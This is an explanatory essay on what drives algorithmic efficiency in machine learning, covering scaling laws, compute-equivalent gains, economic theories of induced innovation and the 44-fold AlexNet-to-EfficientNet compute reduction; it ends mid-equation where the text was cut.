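# What drives algorithmic efficiency in machine learning, and why some research directions stall

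## What algorithmic efficiency is, and three accounts of where it comes from

Algorithmic efficiency in machine learning is how little computation a method needs to reach a stated level of performance. It has improved quickly. Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI reported in 2020 that by 2019 an image classifier could match a landmark 2012 system with 44 times less computation. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated a faster rate for language models, with the computation needed for a given result halving about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. It is less clear what caused these gains. Many of the researchers behind them wanted better models and weren't thinking much about saving computation. Computing budgets also grew enormously over the same years, and some groups did set out to make training more efficient. Abandoned research directions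 are also evidence, because they show what happens to progress when the effort stops.

### Training compute, loss and scaling laws

A machine-learning model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training means repeatedly feeding the model examples, measuring its errors and adjusting the parameters to reduce those errors. A language model starts with pretraining, where it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Running the finished model to produce output is called inference. A developer pays for training once and for inference every time somebody uses the model.

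Training compute, C, is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), such as additions and multiplications, used to train a model. For ordinary language models, C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Training a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

Performance must also be measured, and in pretraining the usual measure is loss, which quantifies prediction error. If a model assigns a probability of one in four to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is ln 4, or about 1.39. The model's loss is the average over a long text, and lower is better. Perplexity is e raised to the loss (4 in this example), so "log-perplexity" is another name for loss.

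Loss falls in a fairly regular way as models and datasets grow, and a scaling law is a fitted formula for that fall. Ho and colleagues start from this one:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss and E is a floor that scaling cannot remove. The second term is the error due to the model's limited size, and the third is the error due to limited data. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to experiments. Returns diminish steeply because each halving of an error term requires multiplying the parameters or data by the same factor. A better algorithm changes the constants so that a smaller N and D give the same loss.

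### The compute-equivalent gain

Suppose an old method needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain loss and a new method needs 2.5 × 10²³. The compute-equivalent gain is the ratio of the two, 4. The old method is the reference algorithm, and the gain is defined only relative to it.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) introduced the measure, starting from two models trained with the same compute C, one with the new technique and one without. The model with the technique performs better, and C′ is the estimated compute the old approach would have needed to match it. The gain is C′/C. Estimating C′ is difficult because often nobody has trained the larger old-style model, so the estimate has to come from a bigger model somebody else built or from an extrapolated curve. Both models also need good tuning, because a poorly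 tuned baseline makes the new technique look better than it is.

The two procedures agree when the gain is the same at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) lets the gain vary with scale by defining it as a function f(C). The new method needs only C/f(C) compute to match the old method's result at compute C. A gain that changes with C is scale-dependent.

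Because gains compound, a total gain of G over T years is a yearly factor of G^(1/T), not G/T, and the halving time is T × ln 2 / ln G. Say the fourfold gain above took three years. A fourfold gain is two halvings, so the compute requirement halved every 18 months, and the yearly factor is the cube root of 4, about 1.59. Conversely, a halving time of eight months means a yearly factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8. These yearly rates are averages, so one invention that arrived in a single week would give the same figure as a hundred small ones spread evenly over the period, if the total gain were the same.

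Forecasters care how fast algorithmic efficiency grows because errors in this rate compound. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast put human-level AI around the 2050s, which now looks much too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces most of the error to her assumption that efficiency would grow about 30% a year, when the later estimate was 200%. The rate also affects whether AI systems that do AI research could keep speeding up their own progress on a fixed stock of chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, attributes 45% of the uncertainty on that question to this rate.

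### Kinds of efficiency that come apart

Efficiency can mean using less training FLOP, inference compute, data, time, electricity, or money. These often fall together, so it is easy to report a reduction in one and let readers assume the others fell too.

*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) is the clearest counterexample. Attention is the step in which a Transformer, the design behind most current language models, compares every token in a text with every other, producing a large square table of scores. Standard code writes that table to the graphics chip's large, slow memory and then reads it back. FlashAttention instead works through the table in blocks small enough for the chip's fast memory, and recomputes scores during training when it needs them again. The output is exactly the same. In a test on a version of the language model GPT-2, the arithmetic rose 13%, from 66.6 to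 75.2 billion FLOP, but memory traffic fell from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes. The step ran almost six times faster, taking 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7. Whole training runs sped up less. They were about three times faster than common implementations on GPT-2, and 15% faster than a speed record on another model.

Reducing a model's FLOP count can also make it slower. In *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning*, Bartoldson, Kailkhura and Blalock (2022) split the large matrices in ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, into products of smaller ones. The FLOP count dropped a lot, but the model ran slower.

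*The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) collects cases in which the choice of measure reverses a ranking. The Universal Transformer reuses one set of parameters at every layer, so it ranks well by parameter count but poorly by FLOP. The reverse is true of the Switch Transformer, which holds many sets of parameters but sends each token through only a few of them. Among image classifiers, the EfficientNet family had the best accuracy for a given number of FLOP or parameters, while Swin Transformers had the best accuracy for a given speed. Parameter count can also be a very poor guide to compute. A vision model that cuts the input image into 64-pixel squares instead of 8-pixel ones has slightly more parameters but uses about 84 times fewer FLOP.

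Methods that save training compute can also increase the compute needed to run a model. Asking a model to reason step by step requires no extra training, and Davidson and colleagues estimate that it improves performance on many benchmarks by more than a ninefold increase in training compute would. It also uses about ten times as much compute for inference. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how many people use the model.

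Algorithms can also become more efficient in their use of data, separately from their use of compute. In *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) attribute more than three quarters of algorithmic progress in image classification to better use of compute and the rest to better use of data.

The falling cost of training a model reflects several kinds of progress. Training GPT-2 cost roughly $43,000 in 2019, and seven years later a small open project called nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026), a self-described non-expert, offers a rough guess at the breakdown of this 600-fold saving: 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from tuning the code to the machine and 8× from better training data. If these guesses are about right, training FLOP fell around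 40-fold, and most of that came from choosing better text. A compute-equivalent gain counts better text as progress even though it doesn't improve the learning algorithm.

### Three accounts of where the gains come from

On the by-product account, efficiency improves as a side effect of research aimed at better performance. Researchers seeking a higher score find a method that gets more out of each FLOP, and that method can also reach last year's score with less compute. Hernandez and Brown describe a two-stage pattern of this sort, in which a new capability first takes a great deal of compute and refined versions then need much less. The pattern only partly fits the account, because the people who refine the capability may be trying specifically to reduce compute.

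On the compute-driven account, most of the measured gain comes from using more compute, because the best methods help more at larger scale. Byrnes imagines a field that switches to Transformers in 2018 and then invents nothing until 2025, only building bigger models. If the Transformer's advantage over its predecessor is ten times larger at 2025 scale than at 2018 scale, a statistician comparing new models with pre-2018 ones would record a tenfold algorithmic improvement over a period with no new algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues think something like this may explain most of the historical record. Sanderson and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, similarly distinguish advances that help at any compute budget from "compute-dependent" ones, which do little or even hurt until the budget is large.

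On the goal-directed account, efficiency improves mainly where a community or company aims to lower cost. Cotra relied on a version of this in 2020. She suspected that the measured trends were too fast to generalize, because they came from narrow benchmarks "that large groups of researchers could directly optimize." Her forecast turned out too slow, which counts against her downward adjustment. It is only a weak test of the premise, though, because the companies building large language models also had plenty of reason to care about cost. The EfficientNets illustrate the account better. Their designers ran an automated search for architectures that used few FLOP, and the resulting models did use few FLOP but were not especially fast.

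The by-product and goal-directed accounts are hard to separate because they differ in what people were trying to do, which the curve relating compute to performance doesn't show. A better method shifts the whole curve, and the shift can be read as a higher score for the same compute or as less compute for the same score. A change in conditions would help separate the two accounts.

Suppose that compute stops growing. If efficiency is a by-product, it should keep improving as long as people chase better scores, because on a fixed budget a better score *is* an efficiency gain. If cost-cutting drives it, progress should hold up or even accelerate, since scarcity gives everyone a reason to economize. The compute-driven account predicts a slowdown. A method whose advantage widens with scale stops pulling further ahead, and research itself also runs on compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025),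 in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model this second channel with the equation

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where A is algorithmic efficiency, E is the compute available for experiments, β captures how much harder new ideas get to find, and λ how strongly progress responds to experiments. In the long run A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Halve the growth of experimental compute and efficiency growth halves too; hold that compute flat and the yearly percentage gain dwindles toward zero.

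That model assumes that compute, not researchers' labor, limits progress, which may well be wrong. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate whether labor can substitute for compute in AI research and got opposite answers from two reasonable models. Labor and compute are strong substitutes in the baseline model, but labor can hardly replace compute once the model accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments.

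Or suppose that compute keeps growing and a community adopts an efficiency target, such as a contest to reach a fixed score with the fewest resources. The goal-directed account predicts that efficiency will then improve noticeably faster, mostly in the targeted resource. The by-product account predicts little change, because ordinary research was already finding most of the savings. The compute-driven account also predicts little change, particularly if the contest runs are small. Any apparent speedup would still need checking, because Dehghani and colleagues warn that people can game training time by tuning a model to learn quickly at first and then level off at a worse final result. A real saving ought to carry over to other models and harder targets.

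The remaining case is when researchers leave a direction. If gains are a by-product of effort, the direction's own progress ends when they leave, though general improvements made elsewhere, such as better optimizers or cleaner data, would still let anyone who returned to the old method use it with fewer resources. On the compute-driven account, departure matters less because someone could revive the method years later with a far bigger compute budget and few new ideas. On the goal-directed account, progress stops promptly and resumes when someone has a reason to reduce that particular resource requirement.

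### Stalled directions

A stalled direction is a line of research that lost most of its researchers or stopped improving, whether or not it later revived. The reason may be a real technical limit. Byrnes describes a long-running disagreement about how common such limits are. One school holds that people working on a problem quickly get close to the best efficiency that their data and hardware allow. The other expects that efficiency could still improve by orders of magnitude, but that this would take thousands of person-years. If the first school is right, as Byrnes leans towards believing, then a field that most researchers have left will often have little room for improvement.

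But researchers may also abandon a direction that still has plenty left to find. The hardware may not suit it. Setting most of a network's weights to zero can cut its theoretical FLOP by orders of magnitude, but the actual speed-up is far smaller because current chips handle dense blocks of numbers much better. A better method may appear, and its lead can grow because methods that seem to train faster attract more users, who then optimize them further. Funders may withdraw for reasons largely unrelated to results. Or the field may have no measure that rewards progress, as when papers compare only accuracy and a method's only advantage is that it saves memory.

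These reasons are hard to tell apart from outside, and several can apply at once. Before FlashAttention, many groups worked on approximate attention, which skips or compresses parts of the table of scores so that FLOP grow roughly in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square. Many of these methods were no faster in practice, and few people adopted them. Dao and colleagues attribute this to the designers counting FLOP and ignoring memory traffic. When they rebuilt one approximate variant to reduce memory traffic, it ran two to four times faster than FlashAttention, their exact method, so that variant at least had not reached a technical limit. But FlashAttention had also made exact attention faster. Exact attention now runs at speeds competitive with the approximate methods, according to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention designs, so there is less reason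 to approximate.

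## Incentives to cut costs: economic theory and surveys of research papers

### Expensive inputs and large markets

The goal-directed account assumes that researchers work on saving computation when they have a reason to. The economic theory of when people have such reasons began with Hicks (1932), who asked in *Distribution and Economic Progress*, a chapter of *The Theory of Wages*, why so many inventions save labor and so few save capital. His main answer was that when an input becomes expensive relative to others, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Capital had grown faster than labor in Europe for centuries, which had made labor relatively expensive. He also thought the pattern might be an illusion, because labor-saving machines cause more social friction and so attract more notice. Hicks called inventions that respond to changes in relative prices "induced" and all others "autonomous".

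He also noticed that some induced inventions would have been profitable even at the old prices, if anyone had known about them. Many improvements in algorithmic efficiency are like this. A method that reaches the same loss with half the FLOP and has no drawbacks is worth using at any chip price. Expensive chips might explain why someone looked for the method, but it could also have been found during work on something else.

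Hicks's theory may not favor saving compute, because compute has been getting cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubled about every two years. Cheap chips and expensive researchers should push a field toward methods that use a lot of compute to spare human effort, as deep learning broadly does.

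Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed Technical Change*, describes two opposing effects on innovation. The price effect, which is close to Hicks's idea, directs innovation toward scarce inputs, while the market size effect directs it toward abundant ones, because improving an input is worth more when people use more of it.

If a lab spends $100 million on chips and $80 million on people who prepare data, and can afford one research project that would halve either bill, it will choose to halve the chip bill. If chip prices then fall by half and the lab buys the same number, the chip bill drops to $50 million and the data project would save more, which is the price effect. But if the lower price leads the lab to buy four times as many chips, the chip bill rises to $200 million, and this market size effect makes saving compute even more attractive than it was before the price fell.

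Which effect is larger depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. If compute can easily replace labor, the lab will buy much more compute when its price falls. Nobody knows this elasticity well for AI research, and Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from their two models. So we can't tell from the theory whether cheaper compute weakens the incentive to save it.

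### Saving compute or improving the model

A lab also has to choose between research that saves compute and research that raises performance, and often the two come to the same thing. Imagine a lab with $100 million for a training run. R is the part of its model's loss that more compute could remove, and it follows a simple scaling law:

R = 0.50 × (C / $100 million)^(−0.15)

where C is the amount the lab spends on the run. The numbers are invented, but the exponent is a realistic size. The lab can fund one of two projects. A compute project would halve the compute needed to reach any given loss. A quality project would lower R by 15% at any budget.

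With the compute project, the lab can match its old model for $50 million, or spend the full $100 million and lower R from 0.50 to 0.45. With the quality project, it can match the old model for $34 million, because (1/0.85)^(1/0.15) is about 3, or spend the full $100 million and lower R to 0.425. The quality project is better on both counts, so a lab that cared only about cutting its training bill should fund the research aimed at performance.

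Pilz and colleagues call these two ways of using a better algorithm the access effect and the performance effect, adapting the pair from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker and colleagues, 2020), where the scarce input was data. The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of performance because it costs less. The performance effect is that the same budget buys more performance. A lab that is short of compute and wants the best possible model therefore has a strong reason to look for efficiency, since halving the compute requirement is as good as doubling the budget.

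The two aims do come apart when a method has costs elsewhere. Say the quality project produces models that cost 40% more to run, and the lab wants the old level of performance as cheaply as possible:

| Project | Training cost | Total if running the old model costs $20 million | Total if running the old model costs $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $100 million | $120 million | $200 million |
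| Compute project | $50 million | $70 million | $150 million |
| Quality project | $34 million | $62 million | $174 million |

With few users, the quality project is still the cheapest option. Once running the old model costs more than about $40 million, the compute project is cheaper. This is the market size effect again, since savings on inference are worth more when the model is used more. A lab that cared only about performance would pick the quality project regardless of how many users it had.

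The aims also separate when performance is already close to its maximum. Pilz and colleagues give the example of programs that read handwritten digits, which have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s. A better algorithm for that task can save compute but hardly improve accuracy. Such cases are more informative about motives than training methods at the frontier, where almost any improvement serves both aims.

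### Does efficiency reduce spending on compute?

If each efficiency gain led labs to spend less on compute, they would have less incentive to find the next one. After the Chinese company DeepSeek matched a leading model with about a tenth of the usual training compute, many commentators argued that labs would need fewer chips and expected spending to fall.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, argued that efficiency would raise spending instead. Others had already reached that conclusion by citing the Jevons paradox, named after the economist who observed in 1865 that Britain burned far more coal after steam engines became more efficient. Epoch AI thought the analogy was weak. Most studies of modern energy use find that efficiency reduces total consumption, and the effect varies by market. More efficient use of water has often led people to use more of it, while better fuel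 economy mostly saves drivers money. The outcome again depends on an elasticity of substitution, this time between AI and everything else people buy. If it is above one, cheaper AI takes a larger share of total spending.

Epoch AI notes that the cost of computation fell by a factor of more than a trillion between 1945 and 2006, while spending on computers rose from a negligible share of GDP in 1959 to about 1% in 2000. It also notes that spending on AI compute has risen more than a thousandfold since deep learning took off, even though algorithmic efficiency has improved quickly.

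Spending rose even as algorithms became more efficient, but these figures don't show that efficiency caused the rise. Investors might have spent heavily on chips anyway, and nobody can observe the same years without the better algorithms. Epoch AI acknowledges that the computer industry is a counterexample. The industry's share of GDP fell after 2000 even though computation kept getting cheaper, perhaps because most people who wanted a computer already had one.

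The argument therefore needs a reason to expect AI to be different, and Epoch AI offers two. Better algorithms make big training runs more rewarding, and cheaper AI services can replace other inputs, particularly human labor. Labor receives about 60% of US GDP and computing hardware about 0.6%, so spending on compute could grow a hundredfold if AI became a full substitute for workers.

The claim about training runs depends on how much later improvements in loss are worth. In the example above, doubling the budget from $100 million to $200 million lowers R by 0.049 with the old algorithm but only by 0.044 after the compute project. The extra $100 million is therefore a better investment after the project only if later, smaller improvements in loss are worth more than earlier ones, for instance because they let a model do a job that it previously couldn't do at all. Epoch AI expects this, and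 says that spending would probably fall if AI stalled at the level of chatbots.

More recent data on inference are mixed. Fortune (2026) reported that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025, even though the price of a token had dropped more than 90% since 2023. But *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, estimates that the short-run price elasticity of demand is just above one, so any Jevons paradox would be weak in the short run. At an elasticity of 1.1, a 90% price cut would raise spending by only about 26%. The long-run response could be much larger, since companies take time to build products around cheap tokens. Still, much of the recent growth in spending probably came from models becoming more useful.

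Spending on compute has grown so much that a method that saves 10% of it is worth far more than it was ten years ago. The incentive to save compute has therefore grown along with compute itself, which makes the goal-directed and compute-driven accounts harder to tell apart.

### What researchers say they are trying to do

If researchers respond to these incentives, their papers might show it. *Green AI* (Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) sampled 60 papers from three leading conferences: ACL (language), CVPR (computer vision) and NeurIPS (machine learning generally). It classified each paper by whether its main claimed contribution was better accuracy, better efficiency, both, or something else. Accuracy was a target in 90% of the ACL papers, 80% of the NeurIPS papers and 75% of the CVPR papers. Only 10% of the ACL papers and 20% of the CVPR papers claimed a new efficiency result.

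The sample is only 60 papers, about 20 per conference, so the ACL figure for efficiency probably represents two papers, and the true share could easily be anywhere from 1% to 30%. The result also depends on what counts as efficiency. Schwartz and colleagues mention in a footnote that 55% of the NeurIPS papers included mathematical bounds on how performance improves with the number of examples or training steps, which is also a kind of efficiency.

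"Green AI" called for the field to change and proposed a rough formula for its spending, in which the cost of a result is proportional to E × D × H. E is the cost of processing one example, D is the size of the training dataset and H is the number of experiments used to tune the model. The paper noted that most existing work on efficiency reduced only E. That work usually aimed to run models on phones or in self-driving cars, so even researchers who pursued efficiency often weren't trying to make training cheaper.

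Results reported on public benchmarks also focus more on accuracy than on efficiency. *On the Opportunities of Green Computing (2023)* examined 20 common benchmarks in vision and language and found that over 80% of papers reported accuracy-type measures rather than efficiency. For half of the benchmarks, nobody had reported any efficiency measure.

Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, seem to contradict all this. They took the 100 most-cited papers from the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, and marked every value that a sentence presented as desirable. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, and efficiency in 84%.

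Much of the gap comes from the coding rules. Schwartz and colleagues recorded each paper's *main* contribution, while Birhane and colleagues counted a value wherever it came up, so one approving sentence about speed could be enough. For example, their sample includes a claim that an EfficientNet beat the best existing accuracy with 8.4 times fewer parameters and ran 6.1 times faster. This counts toward both performance and efficiency, even though it's unclear which mattered more to the researchers. The samples also differ, since Birhane and colleagues chose highly cited papers, which aren't typical, and half of the years they covered were a decade earlier.

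Birhane and colleagues also defined efficiency broadly, covering data, energy, labels, memory, money and time. Of the papers that listed efficiency as a value, only 15%, or about 13 of the full 100, emphasized needing few resources. More often, researchers wanted efficiency so that they could handle bigger models or datasets with the resources they already had. The lab in the example does the same when it halves its compute requirement and still spends its full budget.

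*Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025) covers far more papers in much less depth. It used word lists to detect ten values, including efficiency, in 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. Researchers in computer architecture and operating systems emphasized efficiency and performance, while those in computer vision emphasized performance, generalizability and novelty. Seven of the ten values became more common in AI abstracts over the decade, so more mentions of efficiency could partly reflect a change in how people write abstracts. Word lists also have trouble with subtle statements. Birhane and colleagues tried automatic methods on the papers in their own study and found that the methods favored easily spotted values.

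None of these surveys can show what caused the gains in efficiency. Authors write to please reviewers, so their stated aims partly reflect what reviewers reward. Companies also keep some of their best methods unpublished. And counting papers gives each one the same weight, when a handful might account for most of the compute saved. A better test would be to identify the methods that saved the most compute and find out what their inventors were trying to do.

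Danny Hernandez, who measured the 44-fold gain in image classification with Brown, discussed researchers' aims in *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), a podcast interview with Arden Koehler. He said that AI researchers mostly try to build the best-performing systems, and that when they work on efficiency, they usually try to make models more efficient to run. He also said that nobody, including him, had tried to minimize the compute needed to reach the 2012 system's accuracy. This is one insider's impression, but it supports the by-product account. It also weakens Cotra's suspicion that the measured trends were fast because large groups could optimize narrow benchmarks directly. Many people were optimizing accuracy on that benchmark, but apparently not the training compute that Hernandez and Brown measured.

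## The cost of a fixed task over time: image classifiers and classical algorithms

The most direct way to measure algorithmic efficiency is to pick a task an old system could do and measure how much compute newer systems need to do it equally well. Hernandez and Brown (2020) did this in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* with AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. AlexNet sorts photographs from ImageNet, a public dataset, into a thousand categories. When Hernandez and Brown trained it, its five best guesses included the right category for 79.1% of the test images, and they made that accuracy the target for later networks.

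They took open-source versions of those networks, trained most of them with close to standard settings, and recorded how long each took to reach the target. The compute used is

compute = FLOP per image × images per epoch × number of epochs

where an epoch is one pass through the 1.28 million training images. AlexNet took 90 epochs. EfficientNet-b0, a small EfficientNet from 2019, took four and did about half as much arithmetic per image, so it needed 44 times less compute.

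Hernandez and Brown estimated that the number of operations needed to train a classifier as good as AlexNet halved every 16 months. They compared this with Moore's law, taken here to mean that the cost of computation halves every two years, which gives an 11-fold saving over the same seven years. Better algorithms reduce the number of operations and better chips reduce the price of each one, so the two savings multiply. If the price of computation followed that trend, training such a classifier became almost 500 times cheaper.

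All the networks that set records reached the target with less compute than AlexNet, so their advantage doesn't depend on having more compute than researchers had in 2012. The compute-driven account doesn't easily explain this. Growing compute could still have helped people find the methods. The largest training runs grew about 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and EfficientNet came from an automated search that involved training many candidate networks. The 44-fold figure includes the compute for the final training run but not for that search.

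### Networks built for phones

Five networks held the record after AlexNet:

| Network | Year | Epochs to reach the target | Arithmetic per image (AlexNet = 1) | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 1 | 1× |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 2.6 | 4.3× |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 11 | 0.74 | 11× |
| ShuffleNet | 2017 | 24 | 0.18 | 21× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 0.18 | 25× |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 4 | 0.51 | 44× |

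GoogLeNet was designed to get the benefits of sparsity, which means leaving out many of the possible connections in a network, while still running well on hardware made for dense blocks of numbers. Even so, it does 2.6 times as much arithmetic per image as AlexNet. It set the record because it learned much faster, and it also ended up far more accurate, at about 88%.

The next three record holders had a different purpose, which was to run on mobile devices. Howard and colleagues described MobileNet in their title as being for "mobile vision applications", and Zhang and colleagues described ShuffleNet as a network "for mobile devices". Its successor, ShuffleNet v2, was published with a set of guidelines for efficient design. Of the other two record holders, EfficientNet came from the automated search for low-FLOP designs.

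These designers were probably trying to reduce the compute needed for inference, since a phone has only a weak chip and a battery. Their designs also reduced training compute, because training includes the same calculation. For each training image, the network first makes a prediction, as it would on a phone, and then works backward to determine how to adjust its parameters, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the prediction. Halving the arithmetic in a prediction therefore roughly halves the arithmetic in each training step.

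ShuffleNet shows that reducing training compute was not the main goal. It took three times as many epochs as GoogLeNet to reach AlexNet's accuracy, and it used less compute in total only because each epoch required so little. Inference compute fell at about the same rate as training compute. Hernandez and Brown found that, five years after AlexNet, a ShuffleNet could match its accuracy with 18 times less compute per image, a halving time of 15 months.

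Without these low-compute designs, the record stops in 2014 with GoogLeNet, which needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet. Hernandez and Brown also tested several popular networks from 2015 and 2016 designed mainly for accuracy, and none beat GoogLeNet. DenseNet needed 3.2 times less compute than AlexNet, and ResNet-50 needed 2.2 times less. Wide ResNet needed slightly more compute than AlexNet. So did VGG-11, a 2014 network that eventually became much more accurate than AlexNet but needed more compute to reach every level of accuracy along the way.

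This comparison slightly understates the savings from the big networks, which are larger than they need to be for such an easy target. When Hernandez and Brown shrank ResNet-50 to a more suitable size, its compute fell by another factor of 2.1, bringing its total saving to about 4.7-fold, slightly more than GoogLeNet's. So roughly a factor of four came from networks built mainly for accuracy, and the remaining factor of ten came from networks built to use little compute.

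That tenfold saving is good evidence for the goal-directed account, although the goal was efficient inference and the measured saving was in training. The saving in training compute also depends on which resource people are trying to conserve. SqueezeNet (2016) was designed to have very few parameters so that it would take up little memory. It was 50 times smaller than AlexNet, but reduced training compute only 3.6-fold.

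The efficiency gains were still partly a by-product of research on accuracy, because the efficient networks borrowed from it. ShuffleNet and EfficientNet both use residual connections, which make deep networks easier to train by letting information skip past a layer. They also use batch normalization, which keeps the numbers passing between layers in a convenient range. Hernandez and Brown tried to train a ShuffleNet without batch normalization and couldn't get the network to learn. But Ioffe and Szegedy introduced batch normalization in 2015 to speed up training, and with it they matched an earlier network's accuracy using 14 times fewer operations.

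Hernandez and Brown attribute the 44-fold reduction in compute to sparsity, batch normalization, residual connections, automated search and choosing the right size of network, but nobody knows how much each contributed. They ran only a few ablations and otherwise relied on indirect evidence, such as what the networks' designers credited for the gains. Designers have an incentive to stress whatever is new in their own work.

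### Translation, games and heavily funded tasks

Hernandez and Brown made rougher estimates for translation and games, mostly from other people's training runs. Seq2Seq, a 2014 system for translating English into French, took about 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train. A 2017 Transformer matched it after about 6.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, a fifth of its full training run of 3.3 × 10¹⁸. That is a 61-fold reduction in compute in three years, or a halving time of six months. A larger Transformer matched GNMT, a translation system from a year earlier, with a ninth of the compute.

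In the board game Go, AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero with one-eighth of the compute a year later. In the video game Dota 2, OpenAI retrained its system from scratch and reached the same skill level with one-fifth of the compute after two months.

We can infer little about new algorithms from the Dota figure, because the original system used some of its compute to adapt to changes in the game. It trained for ten months, and the game received a new patch about every two weeks. The Go and Dota figures also each come from one research group over a short period, and Hernandez and Brown treat them as a different kind of evidence from the longer series.

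All these tasks had attracted a lot of money and effort, and everyone agreed that researchers had made a lot of progress on them. Hernandez and Brown expected similar rates only on similar tasks. OpenAI repeated the restriction when it announced the result, referring to tasks "with high levels of recent investment". This sample can't show what happens to efficiency in a field that researchers have left.

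Effort also grew during the period. Private investment in AI startups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, and Hernandez and Brown thought this growth had probably been important for keeping up the pace. They cite research on computer chips, where keeping Moore's law going came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If AI is similar, keeping the halving time steady requires more and more work, and progress would slow if the amount of work stopped growing.

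### Objections to the 44-fold figure

AlexNet may have trained for longer than it needed to. It reached 78.8% accuracy, almost its final level, after 62 of its 90 epochs. If its designers had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a 30-fold saving instead of a 44-fold one. The result is also sensitive to EfficientNet's training time. EfficientNet needed only four epochs, and a fifth would have reduced the saving to about 36-fold. One of EfficientNet's designers supplied the four-epoch figure after rerunning the network with a shorter warm-up.

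Measured efficiency also depended on the training settings. The learning rate controls how much a network adjusts its parameters at each step, and the standard recipe cut this rate tenfold every 30 epochs. Many of the newer networks reached AlexNet's accuracy at exactly epoch 31, right after the first cut, so the schedule was determining when they got there. Hernandez and Brown switched them to a smoothly falling rate, which often raised their measured efficiency by a factor of two to four.

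AlexNet kept its original schedule. It would probably have gained less from smoothing than the newer networks did, because smoothing mostly helped early in training and hardly changed final accuracy, and AlexNet had to reach its own final accuracy. Checking whether the comparison is unfair to AlexNet would require training it with the best modern recipe.

Other choices make the saving look too small. The newer networks used settings chosen for their own much higher final accuracy, and tuning them for the easier target could only have increased the saving. The version of AlexNet in the comparison probably also started from better initial parameters than the original did.

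Hernandez and Brown consider AlexNet itself the biggest omission from their series. Nobody knows how much compute the methods of 2011 would have needed to match it, so the series starts just after what may have been the largest improvement. They speculate that advances of this kind could reduce the compute needed by a factor of 100 or more.

Epoch AI raised a more general problem, which is that the answer depends on the target. If the target is easy, an old method can reach it with a bit more compute, and the new method doesn't save much. If the target is hard enough, the old method might never reach it at any realistic budget, and the saving becomes enormous. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated halving times for different targets, this time counting only a network's first guess:

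| Target accuracy | Halving time |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months |
| 70% | 7.5 months |
| 80% | 6.7 months |
| 84% | 5.4 months |
| 88% | 0.7 months |

That is more than a tenfold range, but nearly all of it comes from the last step, where the target was close to the best accuracy anyone had achieved. Between 60% and 80%, the choice of target hardly matters. Hernandez and Brown also found little difference when they repeated their measurement with ResNet-50's accuracy as the target, getting a halving time of 17 months instead of 16. The objection is a good reason not to use targets near the best accuracy achieved so far, but it does little to weaken the AlexNet result.

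The 44-fold figure surprised most researchers who heard about it. Epoch AI reports that Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, and Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, both discussed the work on the forum LessWrong. Another post there, *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement*, argued that a 44-fold gain is ordinary for software. Its examples come from the writer's own programming. Rewriting a simulation in a faster language sped it up about a hundredfold. A routine in a widely used library counted which English and French words appeared in matching sentences by checking every possible pair of words against every sentence. Checking only the pairs that actually occurred cut the work from about 90 trillion operations to 10 million.

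These examples were chosen to be striking, and a faster programming language doesn't reduce FLOP the way a better network does. But they show that large efficiency gains can remain available in popular software until someone has a reason to look for them, as we would expect from the goal-directed account.

### A statistical model in place of a target

Erdil and Besiroglu avoided choosing a target by fitting a model to the published results of roughly a hundred image classifiers. Leaving out random noise, it is

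P = σ(C) × σ(D)

where P is the share of test images that a classifier gets right on its first guess, C measures its effective compute and D its effective data. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so a shortage of either compute or data holds accuracy down. Effective compute depends on the publication date as well as on the actual FLOP:

C = constant + 0.159 × (years since 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

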